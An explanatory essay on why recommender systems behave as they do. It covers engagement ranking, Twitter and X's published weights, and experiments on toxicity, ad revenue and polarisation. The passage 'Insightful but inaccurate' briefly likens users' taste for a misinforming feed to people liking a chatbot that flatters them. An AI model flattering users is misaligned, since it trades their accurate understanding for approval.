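# The function of machine behaviour: how the incentives of deployers and markets shape what AI systems do

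## What does it mean to ask what a machine's behaviour is for?

Machine behaviour is what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do in the settings where people use them: which posts a social media feed puts first, which trades a program makes, how aggressively a driverless car overtakes. The phrase also names a field of research. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed that scientists study such systems by observation and experiment, much as biologists study animals. The 23 authors came from computer science, economics, psychology, biology and several other disciplines, and three worked at Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

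The paper "Machine behaviour" takes its framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour). In 1963 Tinbergen separated four questions that biologists can ask about any animal behaviour. Mechanism is what triggers and produces the behaviour. Development is how the individual animal acquires it, and evolution is how it arose over the history of the species. Function, which Tinbergen called survival value, is what the behaviour contributes to survival and reproduction. The answers complement one another. A bird, for example, sings as it does both because it learned the song and because of how its ancestors evolved.

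To ask what a machine's behaviour is for is to ask which of its present consequences cause it to persist, and whom those consequences benefit. According to Taborsky (2014), when Tinbergen wrote, ethologists worked mainly on causation, and few thought that function (survival value) could be seriously studied by experiment. Rahwan and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in AI, where computer scientists had learned a good deal about mechanisms and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution.

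### Four answers for one feed

The deployer of an AI system is the organisation that puts it into use and decides whether to keep or change it. Engagement is measured user activity, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Engagement ranking orders a feed by the engagement each item is predicted to produce. Experimenters usually compare it with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

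Take a simplified engagement-ranked feed. Its mechanism is a calculation. For every post that a user might see, a model estimates the probability *p* of each kind of response. The system multiplies each probability by a weight *w*, which the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Suppose a like has weight 1 and a reply weight 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.45, so it ranks higher, although the user is less likely to respond to it at all.

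The feed's development is how it came to make those estimates. Engineers chose the model and the weights, trained the model on records of users' past behaviour, and let it update as new clicks came in. Its evolution is the history of the older designs whose parts the engineers reused. If a site added a like button so that friends could respond to each other's news, and engineers later used it as a signal for ranking, that history helps explain why the feed now favours posts that attract likes.

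One possible answer to the function question is that users stay longer under this ranking, so the company sells more advertising and keeps the ranking for that reason. We can't tell from the formula whether this is true, because two companies could run identical code, one for the advertising income and the other because nobody has got round to replacing it.

The score is also a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what someone wants. The dispute over whether engagement ranking is a badly specified objective is fundamentally about who that someone is.

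### From reproduction to copying

In animals, a behaviour spreads if it raises the number of offspring that an animal leaves over its life. Machines do not leave offspring in this sense, so in *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan and colleagues look to people for a substitute for reproductive success. A machine's behaviour serves a present function for particular human stakeholders. Developers copy successful behaviours into other software and hardware, or sometimes engineer them to spread from machine to machine. In their account, the success of the institutions that build or use AI, including hospitals, city governments and universities as well as corporations, ultimately drives this copying.

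Automated trading is their most obvious example. A profitable strategy spreads when its developers change employers and take the idea with them, or when rivals watch the trades and work out the rule behind them. The same process could favour one group over another. Without outside regulation, they suggest, a driverless car that does not put its own passengers' safety first may attract fewer buyers. Putting passengers first benefits them and the manufacturers, but pedestrians have no say in the sale. In another of their examples, machines are shaped by other machines. Attackers craft inputs that fool an AI system, its developers respond with defences, and the two sides' systems change in reaction to each other, somewhat like predators and prey.

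The example that has drawn most interest is social media. Maximising engagement, the authors write, may lead to filter bubbles, which may increase political polarisation or, without careful moderation, help fake news to spread. Their strongest claim is that sites that do not optimise for engagement may do worse than sites that do, or "may go out of business altogether". If that is right, a well-meaning company cannot simply choose a different feed, because competitors that optimise for engagement will replace it. The authors cite nothing in support of this claim, though it is partly about revenue and so could be tested by experiment.

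They cite a source for filter bubbles, but it fits the example poorly. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term for the way online personalisation might cut people off from diverse views or content. The cited work, *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), by Tien Nguyen and four co-authors, is about films. Communications of the ACM reported that it used 17 years of data from MovieLens, a recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. Nguyen (2014) explains that the team dropped each user's first 15 ratings and the three months after them, cut the remaining history into blocks of ten ratings, and used tags describing the films' content to measure how similar the films in each block were. It then compared users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who never took any.

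Both the recommendations and the films people watched became slightly less varied over time. But people who took the recommendations saw a smaller drop in variety than those who ignored them, and they rated films more highly. Users sorted themselves into the two groups, so the comparison cannot prove that the recommendations caused the difference. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, later reproduced the pattern in a simulation in which people drift towards similar items even without a recommender. In the model, recommendations widen what each person consumes but make different people's consumption more alike. We can infer little from either study about a commercial feed that ranks political posts by predicted replies. Rahwan and colleagues may have cited the film study only to identify the term "filter bubble", and they say only that maximising engagement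 "may" create such bubbles. Still, the study they cite looked at a university film site, and its result points partly the other way.

### Purpose, function and history

Rahwan and colleagues' framework is unclear about where incentives and market forces belong. Their diagram summarising the four questions defines function as the consequences that cause a behaviour to persist in its current environment, but lists "incentives and market forces" under evolution. In the text, these forces are the main subject of the passage on function. The two placements are compatible if evolution covers how a behaviour arose and spread, and function covers what keeps it in place today. The same incentive may explain both, or only one. For example, a young company might adopt engagement ranking to impress investors with its growth and keep it ten years later for the advertising income.

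Part of the trouble may come from the diagram's shape, a two-by-two grid that teachers of animal behaviour commonly use. In a 2021 article summarised in Boise State University's *Updating Tinbergen*, Bergman and Beehner argue that Tinbergen never intended such a grid. They arrange mechanism, development and evolution as causes on lengthening time scales and treat current function as a consequence. This is tidier, but it exposes a puzzle that the grid hides, which is how a behaviour's consequences can explain why it exists when they come after it. They can do so only if the results of earlier performances affect whether later ones happen.

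Function is more complicated for machines than for animals because algorithms, as Rahwan and colleagues put it, "have a designer with an objective in the background". In ordinary speech, an artefact's function is whatever its maker meant it to do. *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, a commentary on the philosopher Robert Cummins, likewise observes that naming an artefact's function typically means naming the intention behind it. Rahwan and colleagues slip into this usage early on, when they describe engineers checking that systems fulfil their "intended function". In AI research, "function" can also mean what a system computes, as a cash register computes sums. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who recommend Tinbergen's questions to people studying the insides of neural networks, mostly use the word this way.

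It is better to call the maker's intention the *purpose* and to keep *function* for the consequences that sustain the behaviour. The two often coincide, but they can differ. In an interview with Burrows (2019), in *Machine behavior*, David Parkes described a shopper who sees a cheap, a moderate and an expensive coffee machine and picks the moderate one. If a luxury model replaces the cheap machine, the same shopper picks the expensive one. Parkes asked whether it is proper for a recommender system to exploit this effect to raise revenue. The system's designers might have meant only to help people find coffee machines. But if it learned to show line-ups that steer shoppers towards expensive machines, and the shop kept it because sales rose, then raising sales would be a function of those line-ups, even though no designer intended it.

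### Elster's objection

Social scientists have argued about this style of explanation for decades, mostly as applied to institutions. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Jon Elster criticised Marxists for carelessly assuming that every institution in capitalist society serves capitalism and survives *because* it does. An institution may serve capitalism but survive for other reasons. Schools might turn out obedient workers, for example, and employers might be glad of it, without the employers' approval affecting how schools are run.

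A functional explanation needs a feedback loop, in which the benefit of a behaviour helps to reproduce it. In biology, natural selection provides this loop. *Functional explanation in economics* (Jackson, 2002) reports that Elster thought societies contain hardly any good equivalent and concluded that social science should give up functional explanation. Elster's standard was strict. It required that people neither intend nor notice the benefit, since otherwise the behaviour could be explained in the ordinary way, by their intentions.

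Jackson thinks this too strict, and for machines that seems right. People sometimes stumble on a useful arrangement, notice that it is useful and keep it, which falls between full design and complete ignorance. Companies often do this with software. One could follow Elster and call the result an intentional explanation, but the label matters little, and his demand for a feedback loop applies either way. Anyone who says that a feed behaves as it does because the behaviour is profitable has to explain how the profit affects the feed's behaviour.

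Product testing could supply a selection process. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one and compares the two groups on some measure. Suppose engineers at our imaginary company raise the weight the feed gives to replies for 1% of users. Because users were assigned at random, if those who got the change spend more time on the feed than chance would explain, the change caused the increase. The company then gives the new weight to everyone, and it becomes the baseline for the next test. This process combines variation, a measured consequence and retention, and after a few hundred rounds the feed may have behaviours that nobody planned or can fully explain.

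This loop favours whatever the company measures during the test, which may be a poor guide to profit over several years, and managers can overrule a result. It also works within a single company. The claim that sites without engagement ranking may close is about selection between companies, which is slower and needs separate evidence.

### By-products

Even a working loop does not give every feature of a system a function. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979), the classic warning from biology, begins with the cathedral of St Mark in Venice, whose dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel, and each spandrel holds a mosaic that fits it beautifully. Any dome built on four arches has four spandrels, so the architect did not make the spaces for the mosaics. The artists used spaces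 that the design had already produced. A feature's present usefulness need not be the reason it arose.

Gould and Lewontin also objected to how easily biologists accepted plausible stories. Barash had placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked it less each time, and Barash inferred that males guard against rivals mainly while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin replied that the males may simply have learned that the stuffed bird was not a real rival. Barash had not shown it to any male for the first time after laying, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

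Suppose a change to a social media feed raises time spent and, as a side effect, fills the feed with political quarrels. The company keeps the change because of its A/B test results, and the quarrels come with it. The quarrels would have a function only if they helped keep people on the site. An experimenter could test this by removing only the quarrels and seeing whether time spent fell. On this reading, the filter bubbles and polarisation that Rahwan and colleagues mention are possible by-products, and engagement is the consequence that might sustain the feed. By-products can do just as much harm, but they should cost the company less to remove unless, like a spandrel, they are inseparable from the part that makes money. A by-product can also acquire a function later, if the company discovers that it is profitable and begins to keep it for that reason.

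### Three tests

Together, the two objections suggest that evidence for the function of a machine's behaviour should pass three tests. Neither Elster nor Gould and Lewontin wrote about AI, and Rahwan and colleagues set no such standard of evidence.

1. The behaviour benefits someone, and the claim names who.
2. That benefit is why the deployer keeps the behaviour, or why others copy it.
3. The deployer would drop the behaviour if it stopped paying, whether in money or in some other kind of success that the deployer cares about.

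The first test is the easiest to pass and proves the least, since spandrels pass it too. Evidence for the second would be a record of decisions, such as test results, the rule for launching a change, and what managers wrote when they approved it. The third test rules out behaviour that persists only through inertia. A company may have adopted a ranking for good commercial reasons and still run it years after those reasons lapsed, because other software depends on it. The best evidence for the third test comes from a change in how a company makes money. If a site moved from advertising to subscriptions and its feed stayed the same, advertising income was probably not the reason the feed had persisted.

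A trading strategy can easily pass all three tests, since the firm counts the profit daily and has good reason to switch off a program that loses money. The driverless car is a less certain case because it depends on a prediction about what buyers will do. Even the first test is harder to apply to the engagement-ranked feed, since a ranking that benefits the company may not be the one its users would choose.

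## Is engagement ranking a badly specified objective, or one that serves its owner?

Objective misspecification is a gap between the objective people give an AI system and what its designers, users or society want from it. These groups may want different things. People who argue about engagement ranking tend to hold one of three views.

Some people see engagement ranking as a measurement error. They believe the company wants to serve its users but can't observe whether an evening on the site did them any good, so it optimises clicks, which it can easily record in enormous numbers. This hurts the company as well as its users, since people who regret the time they spend on a site may eventually leave it. The remedy, they think, is a technical one, such as surveys, "not interested" buttons, or slower signals like whether people still use the site a year later, and a company that found a better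 measure would gladly adopt it.

Others see a conflict of interest and think the measurement is fine. The company sells advertising, advertisers pay for attention, and engagement tracks attention well, so the feed does what its owner needs. Surveys of users would produce accurate answers, but the owner would have no reason to act on them. The owner's incentives would have to change, for example through a law, a different source of income, or a right for users to plug in a ranking made by somebody else.

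Defenders of engagement ranking take engagement as fair evidence of what people want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, and those people report when asked stated preferences. The two can differ, as when someone tells an interviewer they would like more foreign news and then scrolls past it every day for a year. The defenders argue that anyone who wants to overrule those choices because of one questionnaire has to explain why the questionnaire is better evidence of what the person wants. If the defenders are right, the objective needs no repair, and the company should predict engagement more accurately and keep an easy way to switch the ranking off.

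More than one of these views can be true of the same feed, because the objective has many parts.

### The formula and its weights

As in the simplified feed described earlier, a post's score is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of each action. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 2% and 3%. If a like and a reply both have weight 0.5, A scores 0.0525 and B scores 0.025, so A ranks higher. If the reply weight is 13.5 and the user and predictions stay the same, A scores 0.05 + 0.0675 = 0.1175 and B scores 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.415, so B ranks higher. With the like weight at 0.5, B ranks higher whenever the reply weight is above 1.6.

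The weights of 0.5 and 13.5 come from Twitter, which published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, before it became X that July. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. The weights were in a separate file because the company adjusts them often. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation study, gives the published weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, instead gives a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet. Post B wins with either figure, and the difference may be because Twitter had already updated the file once, as Narayanan noted.

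Later releases were less informative until August 2026. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the September 2025 version and found 30 ranking weights, all with a default of zero. X sets the real values elsewhere and did not publish them. In January 2026 X released a rewritten system and again left out the weights, "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August 2026 release included them, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying a post's link.

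| Weights (like, reply) | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (invented) | 0.0525 | 0.025 | A |
| 0.5, 13.5 (Twitter, 2023) | 0.1175 | 0.415 | B |
| 0.5, 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.075 | 0.16 | B |

The weights in such a list partly compensate for how rare each action is, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code. People reply much less often than they like, so without a larger weight the predicted replies would hardly affect the order. Giving replies ten times the weight of likes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that X cares ten times as much about them.

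Other parts of the code are easier to interpret. Bekavac and Mayer report that in 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of posts by authors who paid for a subscription, by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. If the author of post A had paid and our user followed that author, A's score would have risen from 0.1175 to 0.47, enough to beat B. This boost is hard to describe as a failed attempt to measure what the viewer wants, though a defender might say that paying accounts are less likely to be bots. The 2025 version no longer applies the explicit boosts, but an author's paid status still goes into the model that makes the predictions, and outsiders can't determine its effect from the code.

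Some terms in the formula work in the viewer's favour. The August weights include −43 for marking a post "not interested" and −234 for reporting it. If our user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting post B, its score falls from 0.16 to −0.074, and A ranks first instead. Pressing "not interested" is close to stating a preference, so the formula already contains some of the remedy that follows from the measurement-error view.

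### Two models of the gap

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, assumes no conflict of interest between platform and users. The platform in the model wants only to make its users better off, but it can observe only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app and would like to stop once the posts are no longer worth the time, but the impulsive side sometimes keeps scrolling.

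A simplified version with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose a session begins with an average of ten posts that the user is glad to have seen, each worth one unit. After the last of these, and after each further post, the user goes on to another on impulse with probability *p*. Each of these extra posts wastes time worth one unit, and their average number is *p*/(1 − *p*).

- At *p* = 0.5 the user sees 11 posts and comes out 9 units ahead.
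- At *p* = 0.9 the user sees 19 posts and comes out 1 unit ahead.
- At *p* = 0.95 a session would run to 29 posts and leave the user 9 units worse off, so the reflective side deletes the app.

The company would see sessions grow longer, and then lose the user. Suppose instead that it had left *p* at 0.5 and found better posts, so that 20 were worth seeing. The user would see 21 posts and gain 19 units. Sessions of 19 and 21 posts look nearly the same in the company's records, although the user gains 1 unit from the first and 19 from the second. In this model, whether more engagement is good for users depends on which features of the content produce it.

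Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) models a more general case, in which a person values several features of the world but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps optimising this incomplete objective will reduce the person's overall welfare without limit.

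A system that selects posts only for entertainment can improve a feed before making it worse. Imagine a feed with 100 places, whose overall value is the number of entertaining posts multiplied by the number of trustworthy ones. It starts with 30 entertaining posts, 50 trustworthy ones and 20 that are neither, for a value of 1,500. The system might first replace the 20 that are neither with entertaining posts, which raises the value to 50 × 50 = 2,500. Anyone who checked the feed at this point would see an improvement. But as the system goes on to replace trustworthy posts, the value falls to 900 at 90 entertaining and 10 trustworthy posts, and to 99 at 99 and 1.

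Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies: limiting how far the machine may disturb whatever its objective leaves out, and letting the person revise the objective along the way. X does revise its weights, but the mathematics does not specify who "the person" is. If it is the company, frequent revision keeps the feed serving the company's goals and may do nothing for features that only users value. The theorem therefore fits the measurement-error view and the conflict-of-interest view equally well.

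### What users say about their feeds

The most direct test of the gap is to show people posts from an engagement-ranked feed and ask whether they wanted to see them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its code. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

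Tweets that the algorithm chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about that side after reading them. Overall, readers wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18.

The overall result partly supports the defenders of engagement ranking, because users said they preferred it to a chronological feed, though not by much. Earlier experiments inside Twitter, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking. If that extra time reveals a preference, a defender would expect users to express it more strongly when asked. For political tweets, stated and revealed preferences point in opposite directions. That counts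 against the defenders, but it doesn't show whether Twitter was making a mistake or pursuing its own interest, because both views predict the same gap.

The researchers then tested ranking by stated preference. They built each person a new feed from the ten tweets that person most wanted, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. The new feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile, but most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility *towards* the other side remained. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. A feed that its users endorse could still be misspecified from society's point of view.

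The pool of tweets was small, and about half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers used hostility only to break ties between equally wanted tweets, people got just as much of what they had asked for, with far less divisive content and no reinforcement of echo chambers. This should be easier for a platform with thousands of posts to choose from.

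### Which kind of engagement?

A like and an angry reply both count as engagement, but they probably reflect different wishes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of engagement in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed an extension that collected both their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and their "Following" feed.

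Posts from accounts people followed reflected their declared values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values. Epstein, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), traces the mismatch to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things, and the algorithm showed them more of the same. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that offended their values, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from those replies than from more common actions. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, for reasons the study could not establish.

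Replies could matter even at 6.8% of interactions because the formula weights them more heavily than likes. If the other 93.2% had all been likes, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the total score under Twitter's 2023 weights and about two fifths under the August 2026 weights. This is only a rough illustration, since X had not published the weights it was using in 2024.

Epstein and colleagues' result suggests that the defenders are roughly right to treat likes and reposts as fair evidence of what users want. For replies, the study supports the measurement-error view, because arguing with a post isn't the same as asking for more like it. The study is observational, so it can't prove that replying caused the feeds to change. It also doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, since a company might know what angry replies mean and still want more of them.

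One remedy is to rank posts by users' declared values instead of by engagement. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a browser extension that the team built to do this. An earlier experiment, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), found no correlation between the order of posts in participants' engagement-ranked feeds and the order in feeds they had configured by their values. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) likewise distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. Epstein told 404 Media that ranking by values has its own danger, the "value echo chamber", as the stated-preference feeds on Twitter would suggest.

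### Insightful but inaccurate

An experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues (2026) complicates the evidence so far, which suggests that platforms could do better by asking people what they want. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, upvoted, downvoted or ignored 72 short posts on six political and social topics. A further 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on the same topics before and after reading a feed of three posts.

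The researchers assigned each of these people to one of five rankings. One was random, one favoured posts with the most engagement of any kind, and a personalised version of the engagement ranking favoured posts the reader's own political side had approved. A "bridging" ranking favoured posts both sides had approved, and an "intelligence" ranking favoured posts likely to make the group's beliefs more accurate. The personalised engagement ranking left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking did, but participants rated its feeds as more insightful.

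This supports the defenders on one point, since people's stated opinion of the feed matched their engagement with it. It undermines the remedy of asking users, because they would have favoured the feed that misinformed them. The same problem arises when people like a chatbot that flatters them. The engagement objective left out accuracy, which readers could not easily judge from three posts and which matters to others as well as to themselves. Alternatives exist, since the bridging ranking increased agreement in some cases and the intelligence ranking improved accuracy. Burton and colleagues suspect that platforms may avoid these alternatives if they threaten revenue, and suggest that regulation may be needed, which is the remedy for a conflict of interest. However, their experiment did not measure revenue, and its personalised ranking relied on approval from one's own side, whereas X gives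 heavy weight to replies.

### What X did about angry replies

To tell a mistake from a conflict of interest, one has to look at what a company does when it learns of the gap. After Epstein and colleagues' paper appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that X's algorithm had once favoured replies but no longer did. In remarks quoted by 404 Media, he said that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), and that the company knew people who replied angrily were being shown more of it. The month before, X had given predicted replies a "15x boost" on posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

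The published code appears to contain a smaller change. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other, quadrupling it. This favours conversations between acquaintances over quarrels with strangers. X may since have gone further. Around early December 2026, Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the code now labels posts that fish for replies and has a rule to ignore their predicted replies, though one switch is missing from the public version, so the rule may not be active.

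If Bier is right about the size of the effect, much of the ragebait was a by-product that X could remove by changing a weight, and X behaved like a company correcting an error. But Twitter had weighted replies heavily since at least 2023, and Bier's account implies that X knew about the problem before it acted. A company with a conflict of interest would also make this change if it lost nothing by it, or if ragebait was driving users away. The change can distinguish the two views only if it reduced engagement. A company that had merely mismeasured its users' wishes would then accept the loss, while one that wanted the engagement for its own sake would reverse the change. This is the last of the three tests set out earlier. Experimenters have begun to measure how large such a loss might be by hiding toxic posts from some users and recording how much less time they spend on the platform.

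## Does engagement ranking pay platforms, and does it polarise users?

Rahwan and colleagues claimed that sites may need to maximise engagement to survive, and that doing so may increase political polarisation. Since 2019, researchers have found ways to test parts of these claims. They often work without a platform's help, by recruiting volunteers to install a browser extension that changes the feed as it loads.

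### What a less toxic feed costs

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter. They used a browser extension to record two weeks of each person's normal use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a desktop computer. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group. It counted a text as toxic if software predicted that at least about three in ten readers would call it toxic. This removed 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen.

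The group's time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%. They also saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook, or 2.3 fewer per person per day, and 6% fewer on Twitter. At the 2022 American price of $6.72 per thousand ads, the lost Facebook ads were worth about 65 cents per person over six weeks, which would add up to a large sum across Facebook's three billion users.

The same people spent 1.8 more minutes a day (22% more) on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing. Most of the extra time went to other social media, such as Reddit. This result comes closest to supporting the 2019 claim about competition, because it suggests that if only one platform hid toxic content, it would lose some attention to its rivals. If every platform hid it, people would have fewer places to find it and each platform might lose less, but nobody has tested this.

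People may open toxic posts without being glad to see them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much money they would want for reading more posts of the same kind. They seemed to want more for hateful posts than for neutral ones, but no more for posts that merely contained swearing. Hateful posts may therefore raise engagement while leaving users worse off, which fits the gap between clicks and stated preferences on Twitter.

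Part of the drop in use may come simply from disturbing a feed that the platform had tuned to hold attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt this, because Facebook users in an earlier experiment spent no less time there when they were shown fewer posts from like-minded sources. The price of ads is a bigger unknown. Advertisers might pay more to appear beside civil posts, but the history of Twitter suggests that the premium would be small or short-lived. Many advertisers worried about toxic content after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and the average price of its ads fell from $1.75 per thousand impressions to $0.68 in 2023, but it had risen to $2.23 by 2024.

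### Why advertising persists

A platform's advertising income is roughly

income = minutes of use × ads per minute × price per ad

so a company that lives on advertising gains from almost every extra minute. Critics of engagement ranking often propose subscriptions instead, yet advertising still supplies over 97% of Meta's revenue. To find out why, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, ran an experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users. For some of them, the extension hid 82% of the ads. Over six weeks these people spent only 6% more time on the site than they otherwise would have, and the effect on their engagement stayed small over nineteen weeks.

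Facebook users don't seem to mind ads much, or at least not enough to leave. A company that dropped its ads would gain little extra use and would have to charge users, who are far more sensitive to price than to ads. In the researchers' simulations, a subscription-only Facebook earned no more than the ad-funded one and left users worse off. When the simulated users could choose, only about 17% paid for an ad-free version. Advertising and the reward for holding attention will therefore probably persist unless the law changes. However, the simulations hold the quality of posts constant, so they leave out any harm from ranking posts for engagement.

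Users' insensitivity to ads also gives a platform some room to change its feed. Ads make up about 13% of a typical Facebook feed. To make up for the 27% drop in ad views in the toxic-content experiment, Facebook would have to raise that share to about 18%. If users tolerate extra ads as readily as they ignored missing ones, this would reduce the time they spend on Facebook by at most another 4%. Total ad views would only return to their old level, so advertisers would have little reason to pay less for each. This estimate is rough and combines results from two different groups of people, and users may notice each ad less in a more crowded feed. Still, it suggests that a large platform could survive a less toxic feed, even if its profits fell.

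### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested replacing engagement ranking, rather than just hiding toxic posts. In 2023 X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American participants, about three quarters of whom already used the algorithmic feed, to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had, so the study ran two experiments at once.

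Switching X's algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average user from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. This supports the view that engagement ranking pays platforms, though the gain is moderate and X might keep some of it if it went back to a chronological feed.

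The algorithm also changed people's politics. Compared with participants who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched it on were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably.

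Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, although that comparison included three times as many people, which should have made such an effect easier to detect.

Neither experiment found a detectable change in affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. The feeds also did not look much like filter bubbles. The algorithm showed Democrats slightly more conservative posts, which made up 9.3% of the political content in their algorithmic feeds and 5.4% in their chronological ones. However, it favoured political activists from the user's own side and showed far fewer posts from news organisations.

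The algorithm may still have pushed Republicans' and Democrats' opinions further apart, even though their feelings about each other stayed the same. The shift to the right seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. But Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

It is also unclear why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. The researchers note that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, but an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company. The tilt could be an unintended by-product of ranking for engagement.

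### The 2020 Meta experiment

During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

Gauthier and colleagues think that this conclusion goes too far, because the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off. On X, people who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who has used an algorithmic feed for years has probably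 followed many accounts this way, and switching off the algorithm does not unfollow them.

This would also explain a puzzling earlier result. A 2018 experiment that had people deactivate Facebook did reduce political polarisation, perhaps because it cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm.

The explanation has gaps, though. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were older and better educated. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but could not rule out that these people were also more impressionable in some way the survey did not measure. Nobody has tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for Facebook or Instagram users, who may respond differently. Even if the explanation is right, it reopens only the question of whether algorithms change people's opinions. X's algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarisation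 whether people switched it on or off, so the Meta result on that measure still stands.

### What hostile posts do

A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways, and the effects of some differences may cancel out. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of posts on X that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. They used a language model to find these posts and moved them up or down the feed. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part during the 2024 presidential campaign. Within ten days, the change had shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

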